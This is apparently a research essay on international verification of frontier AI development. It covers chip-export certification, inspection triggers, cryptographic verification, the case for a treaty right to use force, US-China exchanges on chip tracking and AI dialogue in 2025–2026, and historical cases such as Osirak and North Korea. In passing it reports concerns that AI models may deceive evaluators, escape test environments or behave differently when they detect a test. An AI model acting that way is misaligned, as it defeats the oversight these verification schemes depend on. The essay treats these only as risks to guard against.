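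*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agency would develop in five phases. Government institutes would test frontier models, form an international network, and agree on safeguards at summits. The agency would then begin to monitor compliance, and it would try out inspections of data centres only in the last phase.

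Chips suit this kind of pressure because so few companies make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. The plan also delays the danger that inspections will supply targets, because inspectors arrive late in a process that Belfield expects to take years or decades.

But the power to withhold chips is unequal. Belfield would build the scheme on existing export controls, so the United States and its allies would do most of the enforcing. The plan also includes a joint project in which these countries would carry out frontier training, and it leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's final phase. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as economic denial carried out through an international agency. The threat of losing chips would also have limited force against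 China, which already faces chip restrictions. A certificate would be attractive only if Beijing believed that Washington would then lift those restrictions, and Iraq's leaders had stopped believing a similar promise by the mid-1990s.

### Inspections that no government has to request

An inspection usually begins with an accusation, and governments may be unwilling to accuse a powerful state or its friends. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest creating a new organisation to continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, even if no state had complained.

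The proposal is based on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states supplied the inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from rival states. These figures describe what negotiators chose and don't measure which arrangement worked better. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and is still an outline.

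An automatic trigger would make it harder for a rival state to shield an ally from inspection. It could also make inspections look less like harassment, although states could still request them. Its main weakness is that a large inference job might set it off. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the trigger's sensitivity for later work and do not say what should happen if inspectors find a forbidden run. The design therefore changes what leads to a finding but not how governments may use it. Member governments could also use the organisation's data to choose targets unless it withheld the raw figures from them.

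Staffing could create another risk. Inspectors at the IAEA and the international body that monitors chemical weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An organisation that could not afford such engineers might have to borrow them from governments. UNSCOM relied on experts from national governments, and the US government debriefed the Americans among them afterwards.

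### Tools that reveal less

All these designs would be easier to accept if monitors learned less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. That person can still see the doors, cables and cooling equipment, so an attacker may learn more from an ordinary visit than a verifier would. Under managed access, the host can reduce this problem by covering equipment or fixing the inspectors' route, but the inspectors will still know where the building is.

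Other tools could show a monitor whether a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. In confidential computing, for example, a chip processes data in a sealed area that even the computer's operator cannot read, and produces a signed record of which program ran. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have piloted an approach of this kind, and that it could be used at scale today. The Oxford initiative is more cautious. It considers the technique ready, at limited scale, for less sensitive work on some recent Nvidia chips, but expects the most secret computations to need serious investment in security. This caution seems justified for a treaty between rivals, because a state hiding a military project has far more reason to tamper with the hardware than a company that has volunteered for a test.

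Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Some Chinese experts also support this approach. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that the two governments agree on a short list of claims to check and withhold everything else. This would include details of infrastructure unrelated to those claims, which matter most to a government worried about air strikes.

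Less intrusive tools are not always easier to introduce. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, given to an international body but not to the public. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand it. The paper gives a high rating to a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records because nobody has to consent to it.

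In their November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues cover the same ground more broadly. They examine how governments could turn general goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary ways to check them. Judging by their names, oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, proof-based verification on technical evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on chips and data centres. The table gives a likely example of each.

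| Approach and example | Supplying targets | Producing a finding | Installing a means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based: inspectors with managed access | Partly closed, because the host can hide the interior but not the location | Open | Closed if the inspectors leave no equipment behind |
| Proof-based: a verifier that returns only a verdict | Partly closed, because the monitor needs no floor plan but may need to know where the chips are | Open | Closed if the verifier cannot send commands to the chips |
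| Infrastructure-based: chips that record or limit their own use | Open if the chips report their location | Open | Open unless the owner can rule out a hidden switch |

None of these tools closes the middle route, because a verdict is still a finding that governments can act on. A reliable verdict would protect an innocent state from some false accusations, but it could also make an attack on a guilty state easier to justify, since that state could no longer claim the inspector was biased. Only an agreement about consequences can limit what governments do with a finding.

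Many of the tools are also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the main international proposals, including Belfield's, depend on cryptographic proofs and privacy-preserving methods that are not yet good enough for this purpose. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, think states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Both can be right, because a monitor can make up for missing technology with more access. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably expose more than one signed after the tools mature.

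### Whether a treaty needs a right to use force

Supporters of strong enforcement argue that monitoring achieves little if a violator can ignore the result. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours binding law with inspections and enforceable commitments, modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors can expose a secret violation but cannot stop a government that violates the treaty openly. They also think AI leaves less room for failure than nuclear weapons do. The world has survived several countries getting nuclear weapons despite the NPT, but they believe a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

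They prefer to mention force openly, although they acknowledge that similar agreements often leave it implicit. They think a clear threat deters better and written rules can restrain the attacker. Iran's experience gives this argument some support. Its safeguards agreement gave nobody permission to bomb its enrichment plants, but Israel and the United States bombed them anyway, and no treaty rule required them to state their conditions for stopping.

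The nuclear and chemical treaties are weaker precedents for Article XII than for inspections. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but has no forces of its own, and the NPT does not authorise one member to attack another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the IAEA's past enforcement problems among common criticisms of copying the agency for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers international inspection bodies indispensable but finds that enforcement remains hard during geopolitical tension. It proposes gradually escalating responses.

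The argument against a right to use force is that it may deter the states whose membership matters most from joining. A government has little reason to admit inspectors if their findings could give other states the right to attack it and their maps could help those states do so. Soviet diplomats objected to the Baruch Plan's punishments in 1946, but Stalin would probably have refused inspections anyway because he was building a bomb.

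Under Coe and Vaynman's two conditions for a deal, such a clause could work in either direction. In the earlier invented example, a state would gain 10 from a secret training run and lose 25 if its rival detected it, so monitors had to catch 40 percent of cheating. If the threat of a strike raised the loss to 50, they would need to catch only 20 percent. The monitors could then see half as much, and with a filter their information would be worth 1.5 to an attacker instead of 3. A right to use force could therefore make inspections less intrusive.

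But the clause could also reduce what an attacker loses by striking without justification. In the example, an attacker lost the whole benefit of the deal, worth 5. An attacker that could call its strike a Protective Action might keep much of that benefit. If it kept 4, it would have 5.5 in all, more than the 5 it would get by leaving its rival alone. The rival would foresee this and refuse the inspectors. If the attacker could keep only 2, it would have 3.5, and the deal would hold.

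A right to use force is least harmful when a state that abuses it faces serious consequences. Those consequences depend on the review of each strike, which is the weakest part of the MIRI draft because the two most powerful members, the United States and China, can block it. Neutral judges could make the review credible, but they would need authority over both countries. Requiring the council's approval before a strike would prevent unilateral attacks, but it would also let either country protect itself or an ally by withholding approval, which is what Baruch wanted to avoid.

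Article XII might change little between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither could count on the other to keep a promise not to retaliate after losing a data centre. The clause would affect other countries more, since they would have no vote on the initial council and no way to leave its reach. The agreement depends on those countries' cooperation, because Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the two leading powers alone would last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

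## How Beijing and Washington have reacted to AI monitoring, 2025 to 2026

Neither Beijing nor Washington is known to have offered the other an agreement with inspections of AI training. Their officials have instead reacted to American plans for tracking chips, appeals by American executives for slower AI development, and proposals for talks. On the Chinese side, a ministry's spokesman speaks for the government. Editorials in state newspapers usually follow the government's line but do not commit it to anything, and scholars give their own views, even at universities close to the state.

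### How a location check differs from an off-switch

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have often evaded the rules. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. American lawmakers want to catch this smuggling by checking where exported chips are. Engineers call this location verification, but it checks compliance with an American export rule, not an agreement between states.

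In one method of checking a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough answer to a server in Singapore proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. A missing answer is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, switched off or disconnected from the internet.

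A check like this is much too coarse to guide a missile. It can show that a chip is in the right part of the world but not which building it is in. That is often enough to enforce an export rule, because export rules depend on which country the chip is in.

A chip with a remote off-switch must either obey outside commands or stop working unless it regularly receives fresh permission. A chip can prove its location without being able to do either, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that it has no off-switch, and the maker may be able to add one later through a software update. Some American proposals, including *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues, combine location verification with an off-switch.

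### China's summons of Nvidia in July 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits for China. In a public notice, the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", meaning hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control the chip, and to submit supporting documents. Its stated grounds for suspicion were that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice contained no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

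Nvidia denied the charge at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that such features would help hackers, and distinguished them from optional software that the user controls. Five days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, repeated that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown.

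The Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* had meanwhile demanded convincing proof that the chips were secure. It is hard to see what proof would have been enough, because Nvidia could show what its chips do but not that they contain nothing hidden. A government has the same difficulty when a rival asks it to prove that it has no secret data centre.

The regulator's fear was plausible, because members of Congress had introduced a tracking bill in May 2025. But the summons came about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, when Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Beijing may have sincerely distrusted the H20 and also found that distrust useful to its own industry. China's later chip purchases fit both explanations. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China even for the H200, the best Nvidia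 chip it could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips.

### Chip tracking in the American defence bill

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether somebody had diverted them. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because a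 smuggler who knows the date can prepare for the visit.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives his account, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review.

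On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. In 2025 Reber had defended optional software under the user's control, but these customers no longer have a choice. The software still differs from a secret backdoor because customers know about it, and no public evidence has shown that the H20 had an off-switch.

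The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Two other measures would go in with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes supporters in both parties. By early November the Trump administration had commented on the drafts but had not endorsed the bills.

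Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the three measures as no chips for China, no equipment to make them, and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States. Monitoring here is designed to serve coercion, because its declared purpose is to enforce economic denial. None of the mechanisms that Rehman and Eastland describe would switch a chip off.

Washington would learn little from tracking about Chinese training runs on Chinese chips. Nvidia has stopped shipping even the H200 to China, so most of the chips that American officials can track will be in other countries. But if American officials first use tracking to keep chips out of China, Chinese negotiators would have reason to distrust a location check that relies on the same technology in a future agreement on training.

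### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for frontier development to slow down. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. In an interview published by the Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao said these evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was in training, and that dangerous capabilities would trigger checkpoints. In November Amodei also proposed letting the government block risky training and requiring a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor, though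 he opposes a general pause.

The evaluators would monitor American companies under American rules, so the plan would not by itself open Chinese laboratories to outsiders. But Chinese readers saw monitoring proposed alongside economic restrictions on China. Zhao pointed out that Amodei's September essay also recommended blocking chip sales to China, preventing the theft of trained models, and restricting unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

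### The Chinese replies of September 2026

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on Monday 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He was answering a question about the executives' appeals and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. Zhao reads the answer as rejecting that framing, not as taking a position on any particular way of pacing development. This seems right, since Guo did not mention evaluators, checkpoints or inspections.

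Guo gave a longer and milder answer the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control. He added that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The ministry agreed with the executives about the danger but rejected their claim to lead the response.

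State newspapers were harsher. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a 14 September editorial in China Daily, an English-language paper for foreign readers. The editorial called the three executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared the coordination they proposed to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A day earlier, Global Times had accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and shut China out of global governance.

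The editorials were right that American safety proposals often come with proposals to keep China behind. Their evidence of a plot was weaker. The three executives spoke on the same weekend, but they run competing companies, and the US government did not take up their idea. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before meeting Xi Jinping later that month, President Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that this was China's position too.

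### What kind of coercion Chinese speakers describe

The table sets the September replies beside other Chinese statements from the same period.

| Who spoke, and when | Authority | Subject | Danger described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration, July 2025 | Regulator | Nvidia's H20 chip | Tracking and remote shutdown |
| Commerce ministry, July 2026 | Ministry | Possible American action over distillation | Sanctions based on false accusations |
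| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Minister of state security | Advanced American AI models | Harm to critical computer systems |
| Global Times, September 2026 | State newspaper | Calls to slow AI | Technological barriers and exclusion |
| China Daily, September 2026 | State newspaper | Calls to slow AI | Exclusion from making the rules |
| Foreign ministry, November 2026 | Ministry | American chip controls | Economic coercion |

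Most of these speakers feared being cut off economically. On 17 November Guo said the United States was stretching the idea of national security to interfere in China's trade with other countries. He called the chip controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

The Chinese commerce ministry's complaint is closer to the fear of a false finding. American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies for distilling American models. In China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a ministry spokesperson replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that the threat was "AI hegemony". Iraq and Iran also complained that their accusers had decided on the punishment before they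 had the evidence. The ministry had an obvious interest in denying the charge, so its statement is better evidence of what China says it fears than of what Chinese companies did.

Despite this emphasis on economics, Chinese officials and commentators are aware that the AI rivalry could involve cyberattacks or military strikes. Chen, the state security minister, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger computer systems that China depends on. According to CNA, which reported his article, he called for stronger AI security in response. Global Times also objected to military force when it criticised the CNAS report that discussed strikes on Chinese data centres.

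Neither writer presented monitoring as the first step toward an attack. Of the statements in the table, only the Cyberspace Administration's notice directly linked monitoring with a means of control, by mentioning tracking and remote shutdown together. China's leaders may still worry about targeting. Their deliberations are secret, and statements outside the table may be more explicit. Officials also have little reason to discuss how inspectors might help an attacker when nobody has asked them to admit any.

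### Chinese support for monitoring, and its conditions

Xi called for monitoring in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as wanting "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, along with a global governance framework based on consensus. Xi's authority makes this the most important Chinese statement in favour of monitoring, but he did not say who would monitor whom. He had used a very similar list in April 2025, when he told the Politburo how China should manage its own AI, so he probably meant that each state should monitor its own AI developers. MIRI collected the quotations as evidence that China wants to cooperate, and its short extracts make the speech sound closer to an offer of international verification than it probably was.

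China already monitors AI development at home. According to Zhao, its regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public. Non-binding official guidance issued in September 2026 recommends that developers check safety during training, and lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. But Chinese rules do not give an independent outsider continuing access to a company while it trains a model, and according to CNA, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. The government's record gives little reason to think it objects to monitoring in general, but it has not said whether it would accept foreign monitors.

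Some Chinese scholars have gone further. Dong, the Tsinghua University scholar who argued that cryptography can provide proof without revealing a model, wrote in August 2026 that governments should build verification tools without waiting until they trust each other. She cited Cold War arms control as a precedent and said that AI verification must be continuous, independent and jointly designed. She added that its designers must assume that states will try to cheat and that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

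But in the same article, Dong criticised American safety standards, arguing that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" had also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Beijing sees tests built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while a Chinese promise without outside verification does little to reassure Washington. Dong proposed that scientists from several countries decide together what to test and what evidence to require.

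Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set similar conditions in May 2026. She supported exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance systems that the United States alone had defined. She also wanted cooperation limited to high-risk subjects, so that concern about AI safety would not justify restrictions on ordinary civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which translates her remarks, stresses that such views do not represent official policy.

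Cai's conditions resemble the equal rights and limited lists of sites in the 1987 missile treaty. Dong and Cai object mainly to American control over the rules. Neither describes verification itself as a threat, and Chinese scholars contributed to the November paper on US-China verification by Shih and colleagues. But these writers may be more open to verification than the officials who would have to approve it, particularly those in the armed forces and security services.

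Kimmel, a former US diplomat, is more doubtful. In ChinaTalk, he discusses *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and that China is reluctant to offer the transparency arms control needs. He compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind.

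The comparison suggests that China may have a reason to resist monitoring besides fear of attack. Khrushchev rejected inspections partly because they would have revealed how few missiles he had. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, and a full chip inventory would show whether he is right. If he is, Washington could use the inventory to choose which shortages to make worse, and if he is wrong, it could decide to tighten its controls. This is an inference from China's position, and Chinese officials have not said it.

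### The US-China dialogue

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue. Their previous formal talks on AI risks took place two years earlier and led to an agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent expected the new talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

The first session took place in the United States in September, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. So the same officials discuss AI risks and negotiate over tariffs and trade. They can exchange concessions across subjects, but a dispute over chips could easily spread to the safety talks.

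At their summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two decisions. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text calls it artificial intelligence.

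The dialogue's agenda is closer to monitoring than its title suggests. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would let each government learn how the other decides whether a model is dangerous, though not necessarily what the other's laboratories are training.

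Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account that had accused Nvidia in 2025 of hiding backdoors, gave a more detailed list in *What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?* after speaking to people on both sides, including someone involved in China's negotiations. It proposed that the governments agree on what counts as a major AI risk and set rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it does not report. The account does not speak for the negotiators, but it was suggesting that Beijing accept a duty to inform Washington, with consequences for breaking it.

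Even so, reporting incidents would reveal much less than monitoring training runs. A government would tell its rival about a model that had escaped control or attacked outside computers, but could keep quiet about every run that went well. The rival would learn little about where the chips are, and would have to rely on the first government's honesty because the channel has no inspectors.

Kimmel gives a reason to doubt that governments would use the channel in a crisis. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for such emergencies, but the Chinese armed forces did not connect the call. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China to rate twelve possible AI topics. They gave only two better than even odds of progress, nuclear risk and the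 use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial talks on AI safety were more hopeful about almost every topic. Both groups were small, and Kimmel recruited most participants through his own contacts.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the presidents' agreement on human involvement in military decisions, so the public knows its terms mainly from what Bessent told CNBC.

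United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or what it achieved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

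### American objections to international control

American officials have rejected international control of AI more bluntly than Chinese officials have. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would help enforce the ban on biological weapons by developing an AI system to verify compliance, but he did not offer to let anyone monitor American AI.

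The United States also opposed a UN body with much weaker powers than an inspectorate, a scientific panel that can study AI and publish reports but cannot enter a data centre. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Trump repeated the objection at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would stifle AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

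The same day, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured moderate regulation for safety and wanted to work together on sensible rules (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026, *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung*, Reuters). The two remarks are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by an international organisation but would accept rules he had negotiated himself. He would then find a bilateral agreement with Beijing easier to accept than a UN agency. But Bessent said the next day that keeping America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a limit on training could threaten that lead.

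In Congress, the measures closest to passing in early December concerned Chinese access to chips. They would give American officials more information about data centres abroad without giving foreign governments any about those in the United States. Some members want limits at home. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. In the post VOA quotes, she did not say how the United States would check that other countries had also stopped.

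Trump and Kratsios defended American independence and economic growth. Neither mentioned the danger of Chinese inspectors identifying targets or stealing a model. Those objections would probably appear if inspections became a real possibility. Similar objections appeared in the 1980s, once American officials had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into American factories.

### Other governments

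The 117 votes for the UN panel show wide support for an international source of information about AI, but not for inspections. China's government has gone further than the panel in its public statements. In 2023 its foreign ministry supported discussions at the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI, according to MIRI. The ministry did not say whether the institution should have inspectors.

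Several US partners have chosen to work more closely with Washington on technology security. On 15 November 2026, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes the declaration as a framework for protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The article does not mention any plan for the signatories to monitor one another's AI training.

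Partners that import American chips could be among the first countries whose data centres are regularly monitored. If the Chip Security Act passes, advanced chips sent to Singapore or the Emirates will need a way to show that nobody has moved them to China, and the Commerce Department could choose on-site audits for this. A partner whose data centre failed an audit would have less reason than China to fear an American air strike, but it might still lose access to new chips.

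## Does monitoring lead to force? The cases compared

Other states used force in five of the eight cases below. Inspectors had already monitored the site or programme in four of those five, the exception being Syria's undeclared reactor. This seems to support the fear that monitoring leads to force, though the attacked states also had other things in common. In the table, monitoring counts as mutual only if the most likely attacker also admitted inspectors to similar sites of its own.

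| Case | What was monitored | Mutual? | Who held the data | What a violation could trigger | Could the state retaliate? | Did force follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, to 1981 | A French-built research reactor | No | IAEA, French technicians | UN referral, loss of French fuel | Weakly | Yes, an Israeli air strike |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | All banned weapons programmes | No | UN inspectors, with some data reaching US intelligence | Continued sanctions, military action | Weakly | Yes, in 1993, 1998 and 2003 |
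| North Korea, 1993–1994 | Plutonium production and two suspected waste sites | No | IAEA | UN referral, sanctions | Yes, against Seoul | No, but the US considered it |
| South Africa, from 1991 | Enriched uranium and a dismantled bomb programme | No | IAEA | UN referral | Weakly | No |
| Libya, from 2003 | Nuclear, chemical and missile programmes | No | International inspectorates, US, Britain | Loss of better relations with the West | Weakly | Yes, in 2011, for another reason |
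| Syria's reactor, 2007 | An undeclared site, watched only by foreign intelligence | No | Israel, US | Nothing agreed for a secret site | Weakly | Yes, an Israeli air strike |
| Iran, 2003–2026 | Declared nuclear sites, and more under the 2015 deal | No | IAEA, which reported to member states | UN referral, sanctions | Partly, with missiles and drones | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 |
| US and Soviet Union, later Russia, 1987–2022 | Missiles, later also warheads and bombers | Yes | Each government | Complaint, withdrawal from the treaty | Yes, with nuclear weapons | No |

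All five attacked states faced much stronger enemies and could do them only limited harm. The superpowers had both mutual inspections and the means to destroy each other, so their case cannot show which mattered more. North Korea had no mutual inspections but could shell Seoul, which suggests that the ability to retaliate can prevent an attack even without mutual inspections. South Africa had neither protection, but by the time inspectors arrived it had no powerful enemy with a reason to attack.

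### Osirak and al-Kibar: two reactors, one attacker

Israel bombed a reactor under safeguards in 1981 and an undeclared one in 2007. The first, Osirak, was a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Reiter (2005) writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were to visit once or twice a month.

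Israel was right that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb. In December 1979 he had ordered his scientists to build one. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics argued that Iraq could cheat between visits or invent reasons to keep inspectors out. Iraq had blocked inspectors for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980.

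Reiter thinks inspectors and technicians would probably have caught any cheating. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and using noticeably more French fuel. He seems to have the stronger case, because some technicians stayed on site during the 1980 dispute and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. But Israel did not trust the safeguards, and attacked before the reactor had started running. Reiter also mentions some evidence that France, whose technicians knew the plant from the inside, was aware of the raid in advance and may have helped. If it did, monitors from a supplier can be as useful to an attacker as monitors from an inspectorate.

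Syria had joined the NPT but did not declare the reactor it was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, and Bush refused. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes his explanation that an attack "with no warning or announced justification" would cause a severe backlash. Israel then destroyed the reactor on its own, and few leaders condemned it. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA and others from learning more.

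Bush's answer suggests that a bad report from inspectors might have made it easier for him to use force. But Israel destroyed the reactor without such a report, even though Syria had kept it secret. The two raids are useful to compare because Israel had fought both countries, both had authoritarian governments, and both nuclear programmes depended on one main site. Israel bombed both sites even though monitoring was very different in the two cases. The comparison is still rough, because the raids took place 26 years apart and nobody knows what Israel would have done if Syria had declared the reactor.

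### North Korea, 1993 and 1994: a demand that nearly led to war

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, which it had identified partly from American satellite images. It had never made such a demand of an unwilling state before.

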